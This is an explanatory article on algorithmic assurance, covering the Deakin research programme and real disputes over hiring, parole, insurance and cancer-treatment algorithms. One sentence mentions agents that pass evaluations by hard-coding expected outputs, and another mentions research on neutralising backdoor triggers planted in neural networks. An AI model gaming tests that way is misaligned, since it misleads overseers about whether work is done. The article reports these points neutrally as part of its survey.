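# Algorithmic assurance: checking that automated decisions match what their human users expect

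## What algorithmic assurance is

Algorithmic assurance is an area of machine-learning research on whether algorithms that replace human decision-makers decide as their users intend. Gopakumar, Gupta and colleagues at Deakin University in Australia introduced it under that name in *Algorithmic Assurance* (2018). They wanted to find the cases where an algorithm's decisions differ most from those of the person or process it replaces. An average error rate can hide these cases.

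Suppose a recruiter receives a thousand applications for a job and uses a program to shortlist them. She will not read most of the applications, so she wants to know beforehand where the program would choose differently from her, and by how much. Knowing that it agrees with her in 95 per cent of cases helps only a little. The other fifty applicants might all be borderline, or they might include a strong candidate whom the program ranks last because of a five-year employment gap. The recruiter might well accept the program in the first case and reject it in the second, even though the agreement rate is the same.

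The recruiter here is the user, the person or organization that relies on the decisions. The applicants are the decision subjects, and decisions that suit the user may not suit them.

### How developers build and test such a program

Most programs of this kind come from supervised learning. Developers collect past cases with the decision that people made in each, such as twenty thousand old applications marked "shortlisted" or "rejected". A training procedure then adjusts the program's internal numbers until its outputs closely match the recorded decisions. Nobody writes down a rule for what makes a good applicant. The developers rely on the pattern in the old decisions holding for new applications. Gopakumar and colleagues describe these algorithms as proxies for human decision processes, and begin by asking how far a proxy's decisions differ from a human's.

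The usual check is a held-out test. Before training, the developers set aside part of the data. After training, they run the program on that part and measure the share of decisions it gets right, which is its held-out accuracy. Because the program was not trained on those cases, it cannot get a good score by memorising them. But the score is an average, and it describes cases similar to those the developers collected. *ALT-MAS* (Ha, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a hospital that buys a system for classifying medical images. The supplier provides a performance assessment, but it may not hold if the hospital's images differ from the supplier's. A firm that builds its own prediction system can meet the same problem later, as its incoming data drift away from the training data.

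The hospital could re-test the system itself, but usually only by submitting images and reading the outputs. Testers call a system a black box when they work from inputs and outputs alone. Access is a matter of degree. Koshiyama, Kazim and colleagues (2024), in *Towards algorithm auditing*, distinguish seven levels, from indirect observation of the development process up to full disclosure of the model. Black-box testing needs little access, and the same test works on a neural network or a simple points table. However, each trial gives information about only one case unless the tester assumes something about how similar cases behave. Gopakumar and colleagues assume that both the human's decisions and the algorithm's vary smoothly, so that a small change in the input brings a small change in the output.

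### The notation

Let x stand for a scenario. A scenario is one possible input to the algorithm, such as one application, or one setting of the conditions under which someone tests it. X is the set of all the scenarios that matter. Gopakumar and colleagues then use three functions:

- a(x) is the decision of the gold standard, the decision process that the algorithm stands in for. In the example it is the recruiter's own judgement.
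- A(x) is the algorithm's decision in the same scenario.
- f(x) = L(a(x), A(x)) is the deviation, a single number for how far apart the two decisions lie. L is whatever measure of disagreement suits the case.

For numerical outputs, they suggest the squared difference, f(x) = (a(x) − A(x))². If the recruiter would score an applicant 8 out of 10 and the program gives 5, the deviation is 9. If she would give 7 and the program gives 6, the deviation is 1. Squaring makes one three-point error count as much as nine one-point errors.

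The scenario of most interest is the one with the largest deviation, x* = argmax f(x) over all x in X. The user also sets a tolerance τ, the largest deviation she will accept. The algorithm is within tolerance if f(x) ≤ τ for every x in X, or equivalently if f(x*) ≤ τ. If a recruiter accepts a gap of up to two points, τ is 4, and the applicant with a deviation of 9 is enough to show that the program fails. Showing that a program is within tolerance is harder, because a thousand applications on which it agrees with the recruiter do not rule out a bad disagreement on the next. Such a conclusion therefore depends heavily on the smoothness assumption.

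Gopakumar and colleagues propose keeping the difference "within a stipulated bound", but they give no rule for choosing the bound, and their experiments report the largest errors found without setting one. The user has to choose τ by judging what kind of mistake she can accept, which testing can't determine.

Finding each value of f(x) also takes effort. There is no formula for the recruiter's judgement, so the only way to learn the deviation in a given scenario is to run the program on it and then ask her. The 2018 paper applies the term "black box" to f itself, a function that the tester can evaluate at chosen points but cannot otherwise inspect. Asking the gold standard about every scenario would reveal every deviation, but it would take far too much effort, and a recruiter who could read every application would not need the program. The group therefore uses a search method that chooses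 each new test based on the earlier ones.

This scheme works badly for yes-or-no decisions. If L is 0 for agreement and 1 for disagreement, a single disagreement makes the maximum deviation 1, so a program with one harmless slip looks as bad as one that is wrong half the time. One solution is to compare scores instead of verdicts. Another is to let x describe a set of conditions and f(x) the error rate under them. Gopakumar and colleagues took the second approach with a program that reads handwritten digits. They let x be the amount by which they slanted and rotated the images, and f(x) the percentage of digits the program misread. The gold standard need not be a person. In their other experiment, x was the composition of an aluminium alloy, and the gold standard was Thermocalc, a simulator of the structures that form inside a metal, which a neural network had learned to imitate.

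### The Deakin programme

The 2018 paper appeared at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. It defines algorithmic assurance as the problem of testing whether machine-learning algorithms are "conforming to their intended design goal". Elsewhere it uses a gold standard, or the algorithm's "intended use", as the basis for comparison. These standards can differ. A designer may intend a shortlisting program to be more consistent than any recruiter, so the designer will sometimes want it to depart from a recruiter's decisions.

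In the published NIPS reviews of *Algorithmic Assurance* (2018), the reviewers received the problem more warmly than the solution. One found the method "mainly a combination of well-known algorithms" and at first leaned towards rejection, but settled on a weak accept and considered the innovative application the paper's strongest feature. Another called the idea very original but objected that one of the theorems rested on an example. A third, who concluded "Young topic, many questions", asked what happens if assurance takes more expert labels than the original training did, and whether the developers may use those labels to improve the algorithm, which would then need a new test.

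The group describes the wider programme on a web page, Deakin Applied Artificial Intelligence Initiative's *Algorithmic assurance*. It gives three uses as its motivation, namely shortlisting résumés, granting parole and discharging patients from hospital, and it wants such decisions to be "in congruence with" the algorithm's human users. It has four aims:

1. To develop a computational framework flexible enough for various aspects of the assurance problem.
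2. To check efficiently whether a given algorithm conforms to user expectations or to a set gold standard.
3. To reveal the scenarios in which an algorithm is guaranteed to be assurable.
4. To fine-tune an algorithm that is not assurable in its current form, using additional data chosen for the purpose.

In the notation above, the second aim is to find f(x*) and compare it with τ. The third is to find the assured region, the whole set of scenarios in which the deviation is shown to stay within tolerance. A program with a bad worst case may still have a large assured region. A recruiter could then, for example, let the program handle applicants straight from university and read the files of career-changers herself. The 2018 paper bears mainly on the second aim. Its method looks for the largest deviation and does not mark out the safe scenarios, but the authors hope it will tend to settle on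 regions where deviations are generally high, and that these regions may help explain the errors and suggest remedies.

Three grants followed. Deakin University's *Santu Rana*, its staff page for one of the five authors, lists two from the Australian Department of Defence: $537,600 for "AI Algorithmic Assurance" (May 2019 to June 2021) and $253,034 for "Assuring an off-the-shelf AI algorithm" (April 2021 to April 2022). The third, $361,000 for February 2021 to January 2024, came from the Australian Research Council, the main public funder of university research, which describes it in *A Generic Framework for Verifying Machine Learning Algorithms* (2021). The three grants total about $1.15 million, more than two thirds of it from Defence. Decisions about people, such as those involving résumés or parole, motivate the research, but most of the work so far has been on other problems. The group's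 page lists two ongoing projects. One, with the Defence Science and Technology organisation, concerns algorithms and their "stipulated use-case", and the other, with Deakin's Institute for Frontier Materials, concerns models that imitate expensive simulators.

The Research Council project also changed the standard that decisions are checked against. Its stated purpose is to verify whether an algorithm's decisions meet specifications set by "their designers and/or regulatory bodies", to correct the decisions that do not, and to provide a platform for certifying algorithms. A specification is a written statement of how the algorithm must behave, and the recruiter may have had no part in writing it. Testing against her judgement takes her time, whereas testing against a specification requires only the text, provided that someone has managed to write down what the algorithm should do.

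In July 2025 the group announced the results of a Research Council project in *Unlocking trust in AI* (Deakin Applied Artificial Intelligence Initiative, 2025). The announcement gives no grant number, but the funding scheme, subject and lead researchers all fit the project described here. The highlights are techniques for correcting biased predictions, detecting tampering with a model, neutralising hidden triggers that an attacker has planted in a neural network, improving existing models and combining algorithms with human experts. Gupta, who led the work with Svetha Venkatesh, said that it shows how to test and improve algorithms systematically even when they are black boxes. The highlights include neither a certification platform nor a method for mapping the assured region, which suggests that the third of the four aims is the least advanced.

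### Two other meanings of the words

Before the Deakin group wrote about algorithmic assurance, Israelsen (2017), in *I can assure you [...] that it's going to be all right*, had surveyed "algorithmic assurances", by which he meant something else. In his example, an unmanned ground vehicle tries to leave a road network while a pursuer hunts it. A human operator supervises the vehicle without knowing in detail how it makes decisions. If the vehicle reports its probability of escaping under the present plan, that report is an assurance because it affects how much the operator relies on the vehicle.

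Israelsen and Ahmed (2018) gave a fuller version in *Dave...I can assure you ...that it's going to be all right*. They define algorithmic assurances as programmed components of an agent's operation that are expressly designed to calibrate user trust. A good assurance also lowers trust when the agent is likely to fail, and it steers the user away from both relying on the agent too much and switching it off too soon. Israelsen and Ahmed prefer to judge an assurance by what users do rather than by what they report feeling. They cite an experiment in which feedback on a system's performance increased reported trust without a matching change in behaviour.

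They also separate "soft" assurances, which are meant to affect trust, from "hard" ones, which are structured evidence on whether a system meets its design specifications. Their survey covers only soft assurances. The Deakin work is about hard ones, so the two bodies of research hardly overlap despite having nearly the same name.

Auditors use "assurance" to mean a verdict on a system. Koshiyama and colleagues define it as the process of declaring that a system conforms to predetermined standards, practices or regulations. In *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024) model these audits on financial auditing and want them to end in a determination such as pass or fail, based on public criteria. The auditor in their procedure examines evidence produced by the audited company and need not test the algorithm. The accounting firm Deloitte advertises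 an "Algorithmic Assurance Offering" in *Algorithm assurance services* for clients who need to know that their algorithms are working as intended.

The recruiter's program can satisfy one of these meanings and fail another. If a hiring standard requires it to shortlist men and women at similar rates, and it does, an auditor may declare that it conforms. But it still ranks the strong candidate with the five-year gap last, so it fails the Deakin test by a wide margin. If the developers retrain it until it copies the recruiter exactly, its deviation is zero in every scenario and it passes the Deakin test at any tolerance. But if she has been favouring men, the program favours them too, and the auditor has to fail it. An assurance in Israelsen and Ahmed's sense could work well on either version. For example, the program might show a confidence figure beside each ranking, and a low figure for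 the candidate with the gap would prompt the recruiter to open the file.

The copied recruiter is the harder case for the Deakin approach, because a test for deviation from a gold standard cannot detect flaws in the standard itself.

### Who uses the Deakin sense

The Deakin sense does not seem to have spread far, though this is hard to establish. Ha and colleagues, three of whom also wrote the 2018 paper, cite it and continue one part of its programme, testing a black box with few expert labels. However, they call their subject "active testing" and estimate overall figures such as accuracy, not the largest deviation. *Distributionally Robust Bayesian Optimization with φ-divergences* (2022) also cites the 2018 paper, but it is about optimisation methods, so the citation is weak evidence that anyone has adopted the problem.

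*A Survey on Artificial Intelligence Assurance* (Batarseh, Freeman and Huang, 2021) reviewed more than two hundred works from 1985 to 2021. Its table of scored methods includes Israelsen and Ahmed but not the Deakin paper. It defines assurance as a process applied at every stage of engineering to ensure that outcomes are valid, trustworthy, explainable to a layman, ethical, unbiased and fair, among other things. That definition is far too broad to test with a single number. Practitioners seem to use the word loosely. In *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), a study based partly on interviews, assurance concerns how people establish confidence in a system's correctness, safety and conformance in behaviour. One interviewee relied on "ground truth datasets" and feedback loops, which is fairly close to comparing results with a gold standard. Another wanted evaluations to catch agents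 that pass a test by hard-coding the expected output.

Venkatesh now works under the broader label "AI assurance", which is how the podcast Don't Stop Us Now introduces her subject in *On keeping AI in check*. The episode applies the term to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a business with little supervision. She is there to discuss who checks that the agents do what they were asked to do.

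## Algorithms that already shortlist applicants, inform parole and end hospital care

Organisations already use algorithms in all three of the Deakin group's motivating cases, but the software rarely replaces people entirely. How much it decides depends on its role in the procedure. Some software makes the final decision, which nobody may overrule in an individual case. Some filters cases, so that a person reviews only those it lets through. Much of it only advises someone who reviews every case.

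People are most likely to catch a mistake when the software advises them, because they have the whole file in front of them. When the software filters cases first, they can catch mistakes only among the cases it lets through. A recruiter can notice a weak applicant on her shortlist, but she won't see a strong one the software rejected.

### Résumés

The screening features in Workday's personnel software are unusually well documented because job applicants are suing the company over them. One feature, Candidate Skills Match, extracts the skills from a job posting and from an applicant's résumé or application form, then works out how far they match. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), the employer then sees one of six results: "strong", "good", "fair", "low", "pending" or "unable to score".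 Two other features are in dispute. Spotlight measures how well an application fits a vacancy, and Fetch searches an employer's past applicants for people to suggest.

Workday denies that any of this amounts to deciding. Its spokesperson told ITPro, in *‘The claims in the suit are false’*, that customers "maintain full control of their hiring process". Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026) reports that employers can switch the features off or ignore them, and that most customers, according to Workday, have never used the skills-matching one. But an employer can turn advice into a filter without changing the software. If a recruiter with a thousand applications reads only the two hundred marked "strong", as she might, the software has in effect rejected the other eight hundred.

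How often recruiters do this is not publicly known. ITPro cites a report by HireVue, which sells hiring software, that seven in ten companies use AI in personnel work and recruitment. That figure covers much more than screening and doesn't measure how many recruiters read past the top of the list.

Some newer screeners use large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots. The employer or its supplier gives the model a job description and a résumé and asks for a score, a summary or a ranking. The model doesn't need training on the firm's past decisions, so a firm can start screening without a record of which applicants its recruiters would choose. Without that record, the firm has nothing to compare the scores with unless it asks its recruiters afresh. Researchers have, however, begun to run controlled tests with matched résumés.

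Amazon's abandoned recruiting program is the standard example of a screener that went wrong. Jeffrey Dastin reported the story for Reuters in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (2018). Starting in 2014, a team at Amazon built programs that rated applicants from one to five stars. The engineers trained them on ten years of résumés sent to the company, most of them from men. By 2015 Amazon had found that the ratings for software jobs and other technical posts were not gender-neutral. The program marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and downgraded graduates of two women's colleges. Engineers made it neutral to those terms but could not be sure that it would not discriminate in other ways, and Amazon eventually disbanded the team. Dastin's sources said that recruiters had looked at the recommendations but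 had not relied on them alone, whereas Amazon said that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates. Either way, the program had picked up its preference for men from the hiring record.

### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, says he has applied for more than a hundred jobs since 2017 with employers that use Workday's screening, and been rejected every time. He recalls in Financial Express' *‘Job application rejected at 1:30 AM’* that one rejection arrived at about 1:30 on a weekend morning, and he concluded that no human had read his application. The timing alone is weak evidence, because an employer can send rejections overnight that its staff decided on during the day.

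Mobley sued in February 2023. His surviving claims rest on disparate impact, under which a practice can be unlawful if it disproportionately harms a protected group, even unintentionally. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination in 2024 and let the rest proceed, partly on the argument that Workday may have acted as the employers' agent. In May 2025 she provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which applicants aged forty and over could choose to join. More than 15,000 have joined. The legal test at that stage is close to plausibility, so she ruled on Mobley's allegations and did not find that the software discriminates.

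The case has since moved on without reaching that question. In June 2026 Judge Lin let most of the added claims under Californian law stand. One of them is that the software screens people out through "proxy indicators" such as gaps in employment history, which may reflect illness or disability. The worry about the candidate with the five-year gap is therefore fairly realistic. In July she refused Workday an immediate appeal on whether job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age law, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

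The plaintiffs asked in September 2026 to represent much larger classes of applicants. According to Duane Morris lawyers in *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, the plaintiffs argue that Workday applies a common screening logic across its customers, so a court can decide for all applicants at once whether the tools produce disparities. Workday filed its opposition on 10 November. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the arguments. Workday says that two companies built the three features and trained them on different data, that each customer configures them separately, and that recruiters decide whom to reject. It also says there is no evidence that its AI features scored the overwhelming majority of the 15,000 at all. The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data the plaintiffs obtained contain no ages, and declined to give an opinion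 on causation.

Workday also points out that the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This comparison is weaker than it sounds, because people who join such a lawsuit have mostly had long runs of rejections, and most applications for most jobs fail anyway. If a feature cut an older applicant's chance of an interview from 4 per cent to 2 per cent, the applicant would still get rejection or silence nearly every time. Measuring the effect would require success rates for all applicants by age, with the features on and off. Judge Lin will hear both of Workday's requests on 9 March 2027.

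Even a final judgment would cover only how the tools treat protected groups. A recruiter would still not know how much the tools' rankings of individual applicants differ from her own.

### Parole and the COMPAS dispute

Parole boards have used statistical predictions of reoffending for decades. The best-known modern tool is COMPAS, which the American company Northpointe developed. It uses a person's criminal record and a long questionnaire to produce a risk score from 1 to 10. Judges and other officials normally treat the score as advice and make the decision themselves. New York's parole board is one of the bodies that use it.

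The argument about COMPAS began with its use soon after arrest, not with parole. In *Machine Bias* (2016), Angwin, Larson and colleagues at the newsroom ProPublica obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked who faced new charges within two years. Among defendants who did not reoffend, 45 per cent of Black defendants and 23 per cent of white defendants had received a medium or high score. Among those who did reoffend, 28 per cent of Black defendants and 48 per cent of white defendants had received a low score.

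Northpointe replied that the proper test of fairness is whether a given score means roughly the same likelihood of reoffending for Black and white defendants. By ProPublica's own counts it did, since 63 per cent of Black defendants and 59 per cent of white defendants with a medium or high score went on to reoffend.

Both calculations are correct, and they conflict because the groups had different overall rates of recorded reoffending, about 51 and 39 per cent. Alexandra Chouldechova set out the relation in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017):

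FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the share of the group that reoffends, PPV is the share of flagged people who reoffend, FNR is the share of reoffenders whom the score misses, and FPR is the share of non-reoffenders whom it wrongly flags. Suppose that 50 people reoffend in one group of 100 and 30 in another, and that the score has a PPV of 60 per cent and an FNR of 40 per cent in both. In the first group it correctly flags 30 reoffenders and wrongly flags 20 of the 50 non-reoffenders, an FPR of 40 per cent. In the second it correctly flags 18 reoffenders and wrongly flags 12 of the 70 non-reoffenders, an FPR of about 17 per cent. No adjustment of an imperfect score can make all three rates equal across groups when p differs.

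Both sides of the dispute compared group averages with later arrests. The Deakin test requires comparing a person's score with what a careful judge or parole board would have decided about the same person, which neither side did.

### Louisiana's bar on parole

Louisiana has come closest to letting an algorithm decide. Its prison department uses a score called TIGER, which sociologist Ed Shihadeh and lawyer Keith Nordyke developed at Louisiana State University. TIGER rates a prisoner's risk as low, moderate or high, based on factors that include their crimes, work history, age at first arrest and earlier parole revocations. The developers built it from fifteen years of data on more than 100,000 people released from prison, according to the university's own account, *Justice Reinvestment* (2021).

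LSU claims that TIGER is at least 80 per cent accurate, against 62 per cent for the thirteen-question tool it replaced, but does not define accuracy. LSU says that 42 per cent of released prisoners return within five years, so a rule that predicted "will not return" for everybody would be right 58 per cent of the time. If accuracy means the share of correct predictions, the old tool would have been little better than that rule. TIGER would be considerably better, though still wrong about up to one person in five.

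From 2018 the parole board considered the score alongside the warden's opinion, prisoners' conduct and the courses they had taken. Tony Marabella, a former judge who sat on the board, told ProPublica and its partner Verite News that he "wasn't going to throw them out" because of a moderate rating. The score also helped some prisoners get out in those years. LSU describes a man released after 44 years partly because TIGER rated him low-risk.

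A law passed in 2024 changed the role of the score but not the tool itself. Under the Louisiana State Legislature's *RS 15:574.2*, the board may grant parole only if the prisoner has a low-risk designation from "a validated risk assessment instrument" that the head of the prison department has approved. The prisoner must also have gone three years without a major disciplinary offence and completed certain courses and any treatment that applies, and every member of the panel must vote for release. A moderate or high rating therefore rules out parole, while prisoners with a low rating must still meet the other conditions. *Louisiana’s Tough-on-Crime Policies Stand to Cost Taxpayers Millions More* (Webster, Maldonado and Alcantara, 2026) says the governor has "largely ceded" the board's power to an algorithm. That is a little too strong, although it is accurate for anyone the score excludes.

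The department told the reporters that about 13,000 prisoners, nearly half the total, have moderate or high ratings, though some of them would be ineligible for parole anyway. Between August and mid-December 2024, the board cancelled at least 70 hearings because of risk scores. Seven criminal-justice experts told ProPublica that no other state uses scores to automatically bar large parts of its prison population from parole. Nordyke said that he and his colleagues had meant the tool to show which prisoners most needed counselling, treatment or job training.

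Calvin Alexander was one of those who lost the chance of a parole hearing. He was 70, nearly blind and in a wheelchair. He had a clean disciplinary record as his hearing approached and had taken the classes he thought the board wanted. Most of the inputs to his score concern his past, and none reflects what he did in prison to reform himself. Alonzo Allen had the same rating and a similar criminal history, but he came before the board in 2021. One member asked whether the instrument might be wrong about him, and the board voted unanimously to release him. Nearly four years later he was working as a truck driver and had not violated his parole.

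Allen's success doesn't prove that his score was wrong. If 40 of every 100 people with a certain rating reoffend, he may be one of the other 60. But the hearing let the board use information that the score leaves out, and under the present law there would have been no hearing. The change in the law also makes the algorithm harder to test. Until 2024 the board still decided cases like Allen's, so a tester could look for the prisoners for whom the board's decision and the score differed most. Now the board makes no decisions about people with moderate or high ratings, which leaves no gold standard for the cases that the algorithm decides. A tester would have to ask board members to judge such files in mock hearings.

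Paroles have fallen sharply, and the risk score explains only part of the fall. In a second investigation, from January 2026, ProPublica and Verite News counted 185 people paroled in Governor Jeff Landry's first two years, against 858 in the two years before. Hearings fell from 1,785 to 714. At the board's earlier approval rate of 48 per cent, 714 hearings would have produced about 343 releases. Roughly three quarters of the drop is therefore associated with fewer hearings, and the rest with a lower approval rate. The risk score lowers paroles only by reducing the number of hearings, which the longer period of good conduct also reduces. Francis Abbott, who runs the board's office, says reforms in 2017 had already released many of the less serious offenders, leaving fewer candidates with harder cases.

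Senator Patrick McMath, who wrote the bill, defended it as a way to clear unrealistic petitions and make the system more efficient. The board's reports show that the number of cases it heard had already fallen by 40 per cent between 2016 and 2023, so a backlog is a doubtful reason for using a score to refuse parole.

### Leaving hospital

Hospital software that predicts discharge mostly helps staff to plan, and a clinician still decides whether each patient goes home. Each morning, ward staff need to know which patients are likely to leave, so that pharmacists, therapists and porters can see them first and the next patients can have the beds. A program can use details in the electronic record, such as a patient's age, diagnosis, time on the ward and recent orders, to estimate the probability of discharge by a certain hour or the expected length of stay.

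In *Real-time prediction of inpatient length of stay for discharge prioritization* (2016), Barnes, Hamrock and colleagues compared such a program with the staff of a medical ward, using data from more than 8,000 patient stays. Both predicted which patients would leave by 2 p.m. and by midnight. The program identified more of the patients who did leave but gave more false alarms, and it did about as well as the clinicians on a measure that combines the two errors. It was better at predicting each day's total discharges. A bed manager may care most about that total, while a doctor would care much more about the false alarms.

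Programs that predict hospital discharge learn from when patients actually left. Suppose a patient is well enough to leave on Tuesday but waits until Thursday for a place in a nursing home. The record gives Thursday, so a program that predicts Thursday is counted as correct. That prediction is useful for managing beds but not for judging when the patient was medically ready to leave. Checking the program against actual discharge times will not reveal this problem, because those times include delays that have nothing to do with the patient's health.

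### nH Predict and the end of payment

The best-known dispute about an algorithm in this area concerns an insurer's decision to stop paying for care after a hospital stay, rather than the hospital's decision to discharge the patient. A patient who no longer needs a hospital bed may go to a nursing facility for rehabilitation, which Americans call post-acute care. At some point her insurer will decide that it has paid for enough. The facility does not have to make her leave that day, but she must pay for any further stay herself.

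nH Predict is a tool from naviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth. It compares a new patient with a database of about six million others and estimates how many days of care she should need, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, a commentary that is critical of the company. In November 2023 families of patients sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota. Gene Lokken, the first named patient, was 91 and had broken a leg and an ankle. The insurer paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. The plaintiffs, who had private plans under the federal Medicare programme for older people, allege that the company let the tool's estimates override doctors' judgement.

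The parties dispute the role of the tool, nH Predict. UnitedHealthcare, the group's insurance business, insists that only medical directors make coverage decisions, as The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* (2025) reports. In Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, a spokesperson for Optum, another part of the group, described the tool as a guide for telling families and providers what help a patient may need. The plaintiffs contend that the tool makes the decisions and that the doctor's involvement is a formality.

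InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* relays a report by the health news site STAT that managers, according to internal documents, set staff a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1 per cent of the days the algorithm projected. For a projected stay of twenty days, that is about five hours. Individual stays could differ by more if managers applied the goal to an average over many patients. Either way, staff with such a goal have a reason to agree with the prediction whatever they think of the patient. Their decisions would then be useless as a gold standard, because the measured deviation would shrink as staff followed the predictions more closely, even if the predictions were no better than before.

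Many news stories and posts about the case give nH Predict an "error rate" of 90 per cent. The number comes from the complaint, which alleges that about 90 per cent of appealed denials were reversed and that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed. Out of 100,000 denials, that would mean 200 appeals, 180 reversals and 99,800 denials that nobody reviewed. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the true error rate could be far below 90 per cent. It could also be high, because illness and confusion stop people with good cases from appealing. Skilled Nursing News' *Lawsuit Against UnitedHealth Over AI-Based Denials of Post-Acute Care Moves Ahead* (2025) mentions the plaintiffs' further allegation that the company approves any appeal that reaches the late stages so that no patient can exhaust the process and go to court. If that is true, some reversals reflect legal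 tactics, which makes the 90 per cent figure an even less reliable measure of the tool's accuracy.

HEALTH CARE un-covered cites broader federal figures, which aren't specific to algorithms. Private Medicare plans refused 3.2 million requests for advance approval in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed about 12 per cent of these refusals and won more than 80 per cent of the appeals, so wrong refusals are evidently common among those appealed.

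No court has yet found that nH Predict made wrong predictions or that UnitedHealth let it make coverage decisions. In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim ruled that federal law blocks most of the plaintiffs' claims. He allowed two to continue, for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith, because he could settle them by reading the insurance documents. The outcome may depend more on what the policies promised about who would make the decision than on whether the tool predicted well. In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered the company to hand over documents, granting at least part of the plaintiffs' requests in six of seven categories (Becker's, *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*). In May the court reset the timetable for deciding whether the families can represent other patients, and in August the parties were still arguing over which defences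 UnitedHealth could raise.

### Mistakes that nobody observes

In all of these uses, the decision affects what anyone can later learn about whether it was right. Suppose an employer uses software to hire 50 people out of 1,000 applicants and finds a year later that 45 of them are doing well. The employer can calculate a 90 per cent success rate for the people it hired, but it does not know how the other 950 would have done. The rate would be the same if the software had rejected a hundred people just as good as the 45. Training the next version on those 50 employees would not correct the mistake, because the data would not include anyone who was wrongly rejected.

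Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues named this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). A label is the known outcome of a case, and past decisions determine which cases get one. The researchers suggest using the differences in leniency between decision-makers. A lenient judge releases some people whom a strict judge would have held. If cases reach judges more or less at random, we can learn something about the people whom the strict judge does hold from the later conduct of those whom the lenient judge released.

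Louisiana would have suited this method fairly well. ProPublica reports that the parole board assigns members to cases at random, and that the two least lenient members vote for parole in about 21 per cent of cases while the chair does so nearly twice as often. But the method only works for prisoners whom some members would parole, and no member can now release anyone with a moderate or high rating. The state will therefore never see how such people behave on parole. It can observe them after their sentences end, but by then they are older and have no parole officer, which could raise or lower the rate at which they return to prison.

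The Deakin test partly avoids this problem because it compares the algorithm with a person's judgement, without needing data on what happened afterwards. A recruiter can read a rejected application and say whether she would have rejected it, but not whether the applicant would have done the job well. The test may therefore find every disagreement between her and the software without showing which was right. The table lists what a tester could use in each case, with separate rows for the hospital's decision and the insurer's.

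| Use and decision | User | Decision subject | Available gold standard | Does an error become visible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Résumés: whom to interview | Recruiter or employer | Applicant | A recruiter's reading of the same application | A poor hire usually does. A good applicant turned away almost never does, because nobody observes how they would have performed. |
| Parole: who may leave prison early | Parole board, which in Louisiana cannot overrule a moderate or high score | Prisoner | The board's decision after a full hearing. In Louisiana, for moderate and high ratings, only decisions from before the 2024 law. | A parolee's new offence often does. A safe prisoner kept inside does not. |
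| Hospital discharge: when the patient may leave | Clinician, or bed manager for planning | Patient | The treating team's judgement of readiness, which can differ from the actual time of leaving | Sending someone home too early sometimes does, through a readmission or death. An unnecessary extra day seldom does. |
| Post-acute care: when the insurer stops paying | Insurer's reviewers | Insured patient | An independent doctor's review against the coverage rules | A wrongful refusal does if the patient appeals and wins. Most patients never appeal. |

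## What it means for a decision to be congruent with its users

The Deakin group wants algorithms to decide "in congruence with" their human users. The phrase has at least four plausible meanings, partly because "expect" can mean either predict or require. A recruiter who has used a shortlisting program for a year may predict that it will rank applicants with career gaps last but require it to judge them fairly, so the program can behave as she predicts without meeting her requirement.

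Each meaning implies a different test:

| Meaning of congruence | What the tester compares | The algorithm passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Expert match: it decides as the expert would | Its decision and the expert's decision on the same case | The gap stays within tolerance in every scenario |
| Specification: it does what a written rule requires | Its decision and the rule | The rule allows every decision it makes |
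| Predictability: it succeeds and fails where its users predict | The users' forecasts of where it will be right, and where it really is right | The forecasts are accurate, above all where users rely on it without checking |
| Values: it serves the purposes behind the decision | The result of its decision and the best available result, both scored by what the user cares about | The loss stays within tolerance in every scenario |

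### Expert match and Watson for Oncology

Researchers often judged Watson for Oncology, an IBM program that recommended cancer treatments, by comparing its recommendations with those of a hospital's tumour board, a group of specialists who agree on a treatment for each patient. The share of patients for whom the two matched is called the concordance.

Concordance was usually high, but it varied a good deal by cancer and country. *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence* collects several results. In India, Watson matched the board for 93 per cent of breast cancers, 96.4 per cent of lung cancers and 81 per cent of colon cancers. In China, the figures were 96.9 per cent for lung cancer and 79 per cent for breast cancer. A Thai study of 590 cases found about 80 per cent concordance overall, but only 56 per cent for retrospective cervical cancer cases. *Artificial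 Intelligence in Decision-Making for Colorectal Cancer Treatment Strategy* reports 91 per cent concordance across 250 patients with colorectal cancer at a Shanghai hospital, and 72 per cent for those with stage II rectal cancer.

Agreement was much lower for gastric cancer. In *Concordance Between Watson for Oncology and a Multidisciplinary Clinical Decision-Making Team*, Tian, Liu and colleagues (2020) studied 235 patients. Watson "recommended" the team's choice for 43 per cent of them and listed it "for consideration" for another 11.5 per cent. In *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application*, Zhou, Zeng and Li (2021) pooled nine studies with 2,463 patients and counted both categories as agreement. Counting both is generous, because a program that lists several options has several chances to match.

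These rates do not show whether Watson or the board was right when they differed. In China they disagreed mainly because of cost, and in Thailand often because of regional guidelines. A board is not mistaken to choose a drug its patients can afford, even though Watson's advice may have been sound for a richer hospital. Agreement also does not show that patients did better on the agreed treatment.

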